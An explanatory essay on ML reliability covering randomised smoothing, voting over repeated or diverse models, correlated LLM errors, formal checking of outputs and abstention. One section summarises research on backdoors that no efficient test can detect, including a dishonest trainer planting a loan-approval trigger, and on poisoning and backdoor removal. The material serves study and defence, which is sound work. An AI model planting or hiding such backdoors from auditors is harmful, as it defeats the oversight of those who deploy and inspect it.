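Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It does not require analysing the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tightest possible guarantee for the usual version of this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that a noisy copy gets the leading label with probability p_A, and that no other label has a probability above p_B. The majority label then cannot change if the total change to the image is smaller than

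(σ/2) · (z(p_A) − z(p_B))

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so their labels cannot be very different on average. Changing the image by a distance d can lower z(p_A) and raise z(p_B) by at most d/σ each. The leading label therefore cannot change as long as 2d/σ is smaller than the gap between z(p_A) and z(p_B).

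With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two z values are about 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is about 1.16. The system has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives a p_A of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and a radius of about 1.4. A million unanimous copies would raise the radius only to about 2.3. More noise can enlarge the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify.

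The method works on networks of any size, because it needs only their outputs. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence was feasible on that collection.

A radius of 0.5 allows only small changes. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A change spread evenly over all of them can move each value by only about a third of a brightness step, while a change to a single value can move it by half its range.

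A strange but legitimate input is usually much further away than the certified distance. Snow on a road sign changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a certificate for the clean sign does not cover the snowy one. The system could compute a new certificate for the snowy image, but that would guarantee only that nearby images get the same label, and the label could be wrong for all of them. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on regions of other shapes, which could allow larger changes in some directions, though someone would still need to know which directions matter.

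### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some failures provably cannot be found by any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by making a slight change, such as altering a few digits in the requested amount. The bank would see normal accuracy in its tests.

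The paper proves two versions of this result, which differ in what the bank can inspect. In the black-box version, the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company can then backdoor any model so that no efficient test will find even one application on which the honest and backdoored models disagree. This requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption that most of modern cryptography also depends on.

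In the white-box version, the bank can also examine every parameter and all the training data. The proof then covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, whose parameters are chosen randomly, and it assumes that the company controls the random choices. It also needs stronger assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are, some of which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

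The white-box result also limits verifiers. A correct verifier never certifies a backdoored network as robust, so if it often certified the honest versions quickly, it could be used to tell the two apart efficiently, which the theorem rules out. For the kinds of network the theorem covers, a correct verifier must therefore nearly always fail to certify them or take too long. This is consistent with the competition results, because those networks were trained by other methods and complete verifiers may need an enormous amount of time.

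*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends earlier results on undetectable backdoors to a class of deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect these backdoors, but the networks must begin with a fixed random layer and meet other conditions. The paper also describes an earlier extension to language models, which relies on a cryptographic technique that is far from practical. Nobody has shown that a company could hide such a backdoor in an ordinary frontier model from someone with full access to its parameters.

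Attackers who can only poison training data also face a limit. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Installing such a backdoor requires the training process to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat that process and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

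In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy and both failed when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be very difficult to get before an attack, so the proof does not give auditors a way to detect an unknown backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

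A defender might remove a backdoor from a model without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. The idea comes from earlier work on programs that correct their own mistakes.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 45, a user could pick a random number, such as 60, and ask the program for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The correct answers are 87 and 85. Adding those gives 172, or 72 modulo 100, which is also 27 + 45. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer therefore almost always gives the right result, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

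Self-correction queries the model on random inputs from the whole range, where a model with good average accuracy is usually right. Randomised smoothing instead queries inputs close to the original, and an attacker may have corrupted all of them. The 2022 backdoor paper proposed smoothing as a partial defence, but it works only if the noise it adds is larger than the change that activates the backdoor.

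To combine the answers, the defender must know something about the structure of the problem. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that their methods work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender must also know how the inputs are distributed. In the basic method for linear formulas, small errors in the model can grow in proportion to the number of input values. Nobody knows of a similar structure for recognising photographs or answering questions. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

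### Checking outputs instead of models

Every proof about a model needs a precise statement of what the model must do. For an aircraft system with five numerical inputs, engineers can write down which advice is acceptable at each distance and speed. Image researchers avoid defining what a cat looks like by requiring only that the model give the same label to all images close to a given photograph.

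Neither approach works for open-ended text such as medical advice, because nobody can yet write down the property to prove or describe every way a patient might ask. A second model could score the advice, but a proof would then show only that the answers get high scores from that model, which could have hidden errors of its own.

In code and mathematics, a program can check each answer. If a language model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small checking program can confirm every step. Software verifiers can check code in a similar way. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th annual competition for these verifiers. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) uses language models to write proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware).

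Checking outputs makes the model's own reliability much less important. As long as the checker accepts only correct proofs, pass@k matters more than the success rate of a single attempt. A model that proves a theorem in only 10% of independent attempts has a pass@50 above 99%. If a hidden error means the model never succeeds on some theorem, the user gets no proof rather than a false one. The check also remains valid if the provider changes the model, runs it on a faulty chip or has planted a backdoor in it.

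The user still has to state the right requirement. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Such omissions are harder to notice in a large system. If a language model writes both the specification and the code, it may make the same mistake in both.

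## Voting, redundancy and knowing when to abstain

For most requests, no program can prove that an answer is right, so developers often compare it with other answers. They can run one model several times or run several different models, and they can withhold an answer when the runs disagree. How much this helps depends on whether a system can fail on any input, like System A, or always fails on the same tenth of inputs, like System B.

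### Voting over repeated runs

Suppose System A answers a yes-or-no question three times and the software returns the majority answer. If each run fails independently with probability q, the majority is wrong with probability

3q² − 2q³

which is 2.8% when q is 0.1. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time, and a majority of five is right 99.1% of the time. Voting does nothing for System B, which gives three right answers on most inputs and three wrong answers on the rest.

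Voting pushes the success rate on each input, p_x, towards 1 or 0. If p_x is 0.4 and all the wrong runs give the same answer, a majority vote of three runs is right 35% of the time, and adding votes makes it worse. If the wrong answers differ from each other, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Voting also requires outputs that can be compared, which is difficult with essays because even good ones won't match word for word. If an agent sends an email on each attempt, voting afterwards doesn't help because the emails have already been sent.

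Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model repeats a wrong answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course sampled 50 answers to each of many questions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on most questions. On 28% of the questions, it was this consistent for every participant who tried them, yet at most 30% of the samples were right. Taking a majority vote over more samples would not correct these errors. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the 28% figure may not apply to current models.

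### A million steps without an error

The strongest result for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

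MAKER makes a separate request for each move and keeps sampling answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. With a required lead of two votes, its chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three, which MAKER used, it is 99.9%. Even a model like System A, which is right 90% of the time, would have a 98% chance with a lead of eight. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs just a few more votes per step.

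These figures depend on errors being independent, and several features of the task helped make them nearly so. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each request contained only the rules, the previous move and the current position, so confusion could not build up over a long conversation. The moves were also all of the same kind and about equally hard. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times.

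The answers were also easy to compare because each consisted of one move and the resulting position, so the software could look for exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each vote, because long sequences rarely match exactly. The researchers knew the correct moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose the lead before paying for the full run.

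One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. In sample answers in the paper, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and moved the wrong disk. Two of these answers chose the same wrong move but wrote down different resulting positions, so their votes went to separate candidates. If the model had usually given the same wrong answer on even one move, the whole run would probably have failed.

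The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve this puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out a known plan, which is only part of most real work. In a preliminary experiment, a version of MAKER divided the task into steps on its own and multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly, but arithmetic, like the puzzle, has exact answers and natural small steps. It is much less clear how to divide an insurance dispute into steps that a model nearly always gets right.

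### Voting on whether to accept an answer

Models can also vote on whether an answer is acceptable, so answers don't need to match. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026), one model wrote an answer and six copies of a similar model checked it. If fewer than four approved, the first model wrote a new answer.

In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave in or made another error 62% of the time. A majority vote over its answers could have made this worse, because most of them were wrong. The checkers cut the failure rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. In the other test, the checkers reduced how often a customer-service bot revealed a password from 22% to 3.2%.

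Watts and Sokol estimate from approval rates in small samples that more checkers could reduce the failure rate to one in a trillion, at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Their data fall far short of supporting this, since they come from one prompt per task and at most 100 answers to each. The estimates also require that the answer the checkers approve most often is safe, which Watts and Sokol say nobody can guarantee with so many possible answers. If the checkers nearly always approve one rare bad answer, adding more checkers will not remove it. The method therefore works on failures that the checkers recognise more often than not, even if the first model makes them repeatedly, but it can't fix a mistake that both models share.

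### Programs written independently

The obvious way to help System B is to add different systems, since another system may succeed where it fails. Engineers tried this long before language models, with N-version programming. Several teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs fail independently, the formula for three runs also applies to three programs.

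*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a further million.

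The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But as many as eight failed on the same input. The average failure rate was about 0.07%. If failures had been independent, the chance of eight programs failing on the same input even once in the million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. A statistical test rejected independence with 99% confidence.

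Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would still make similar mistakes, for example at the boundaries between cases. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. They concluded that engineers should use the method with care and allow for shared failures when they estimate its reliability. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) finds clear evidence that diverse programs improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much. For a particular set of programs, someone has to measure how strongly the failures depend on each other, which is hard.

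Butler and Finelli explain why testing whether failures are independent becomes impossible for very reliable systems. Suppose each of three programs fails once in a million executions. If failures are independent, a majority of the three fails about three times in a trillion. If the programs run once a second, that is about one majority failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a majority failure in an hour could be from zero to about 1%.

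Testing can disprove independence when joint failures are common, but it can't confirm independence at the very low failure rates that aircraft require. In another of their examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, which would imply roughly three joint failures in ten billion hours if the programs were independent. If the true rate were one joint failure in ten million hours, a 100-year test would have less than a 10% chance of revealing one. Engineers who took a test with no joint failures as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

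### Different language models, similar mistakes

AI makes diverse programs much cheaper to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents and finds that groups of programs that vote are more reliable on average than single programs. However, this improvement does not show that the agents fail independently.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

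Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because two accurate models would then give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and these mislead a vote regardless of why they are tempting.

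Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such correlations do to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6.

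The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, where "right" means agreeing with the majority of 100 people. Its best member was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People disagreed a lot among themselves on a third of the items, but Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall.

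An average correlation between pairs of models also doesn't show how often every model fails at once. When that happens, no vote can choose the right answer, because none of the models gave it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate directly for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A perfect method of choosing among the models could therefore have reached 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

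Question format made a large difference to how often all the models failed together. At least one of 52 models answered each multiple-choice GPQA question correctly, perhaps partly by guessing. When Chen removed the options from the same kind of question, every model failed on the same 10 of 79. These counts are small, but they suggest that multiple-choice tests make groups of models look safer than they would be on open-ended requests.

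Choosing models for variety alone can lower accuracy. In Chen's tests of three-model votes, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three models on a hard test, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were equally accurate, a vote among three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three samples from the best one.

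Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a different model family may not help much. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 4.2% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing both error rates to 8% has the same effect.

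The researchers compared pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers that judged whether a claim was true from each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer choosing a second model as a checker should therefore usually look for accuracy first.

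### Confidence and coverage

A system can also abstain, or give no answer, when it is likely to be wrong. To abstain, it needs a confidence score for each answer and a threshold below which it withholds the answer. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of requests that get an answer, but should reduce the error rate among the remaining answers.

Agreement between runs is one possible score for deciding when to abstain. Two runs of System A on a yes-or-no question agree 82% of the time. If the system answers only when they agree, 1.2% of its answers are wrong. Two runs of System B always agree, so under the same rule it answers every question, and 10% of its answers are wrong.

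Both patterns appear in Ding's results on GPQA. GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 52% of the time. Accepting only answers with at least 80% agreement would have cut coverage to 77%, but 48% of the remaining answers would still have been wrong. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, a similar rule would have cut coverage to 59% and the error rate from 42% to 28%. Ding also asked GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence and to estimate the probability that its answer was true. On a sample of 50 questions, neither score was clearly better than agreement.

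A confidence threshold can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones even when a model is well calibrated on average, because the model can be equally confident in both. Raising the threshold then removes either no answers or all of them. In the Princeton study, too, better calibration did not always bring a better ability to tell successes from failures. Rare hidden errors also barely change an average calibration score, even if the model is very confident in them.

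Contradictions can reveal some confident errors. A developer can ask a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and then, separately, whether it is larger. If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong, and the developer can detect this without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues applied this check to pairs of models. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. The check can't detect consistent errors, such as when a model answers that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it isn't smaller.

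### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to look for unusual inputs before trusting the answer. A detector might record a network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, then flag any new input whose activations are far from all of them. This could help System B if its failing inputs look different from the rest, but it can't help System A, which is equally likely to fail on every input.

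Some inputs that cause errors look ordinary. In the five-nines study, most of a model's errors on a juggling problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, which is no more unusual than 3/7. Other inputs are unusual but easy to answer, so unfamiliarity is only an indirect sign of failure.

False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failing inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one request in 100,000 fails, a million requests will include about ten failures. The detector will catch nine of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

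Detectors can also become less accurate on unfamiliar data, which is where people most need them. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to pick out false claims among those that two models had both accepted. On data like its training data, it gave a randomly chosen false claim a higher score than a true one 82% of the time. On new datasets, this fell to around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Unusual outputs can be a better guide to errors when a task is very uniform. In MAKER, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and sampled new ones. This also made it less common for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong. Length is a much weaker warning sign when some requests need long answers.

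The table compares these remedies on yes-or-no questions. The second system is also right 90% of the time, and its failures are independent of the first system's. The detector catches 90% of the inputs System B gets wrong and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Remedy | System A: answered | System A: answers wrong | System B: answered | System B: answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
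| Majority of three runs | 100% | 2.8% | 100% | 10% |
| Answer only if two runs agree | 82% | 1.2% | 100% | 10% |
| Answer only if a second system agrees | 82% | 1.2% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Answer only if the detector raises no alarm | 99% | 10% | 90% | 1.1% |

The figures for System B are optimistic because real models tend to fail on the same inputs. If the two systems' failures had a correlation of 0.36, the systems would agree on 88% of questions and be wrong on 4.8% of those.

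### Safe fallback states

Abstaining is useful only if there is an acceptable fallback. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that each used two separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, the programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

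Two programs are enough for this, because the system doesn't have to determine which one is right. It fails dangerously only when both make the same mistake. But a false alarm turns a signal red and delays a train, and a railway that stopped its trains every few minutes would be useless, even if it was safe.

When a chatbot abstains, it might say that it doesn't know or pass the request to a person. A service that handled ten million requests a day and passed 1% of them to its staff would give them 100,000 a day to review. If the staff approved nearly all of the answers, they might start to approve them without looking, and the failures would get through.

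Agents are harder to stop safely because they may already have changed something. An agent that halts while moving customer records between two databases could leave both incomplete. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent work on copies and replace the originals only after every check has passed. An agent can't undo an email or a payment by discarding a copy, so it has to decide whether to abstain before sending either.
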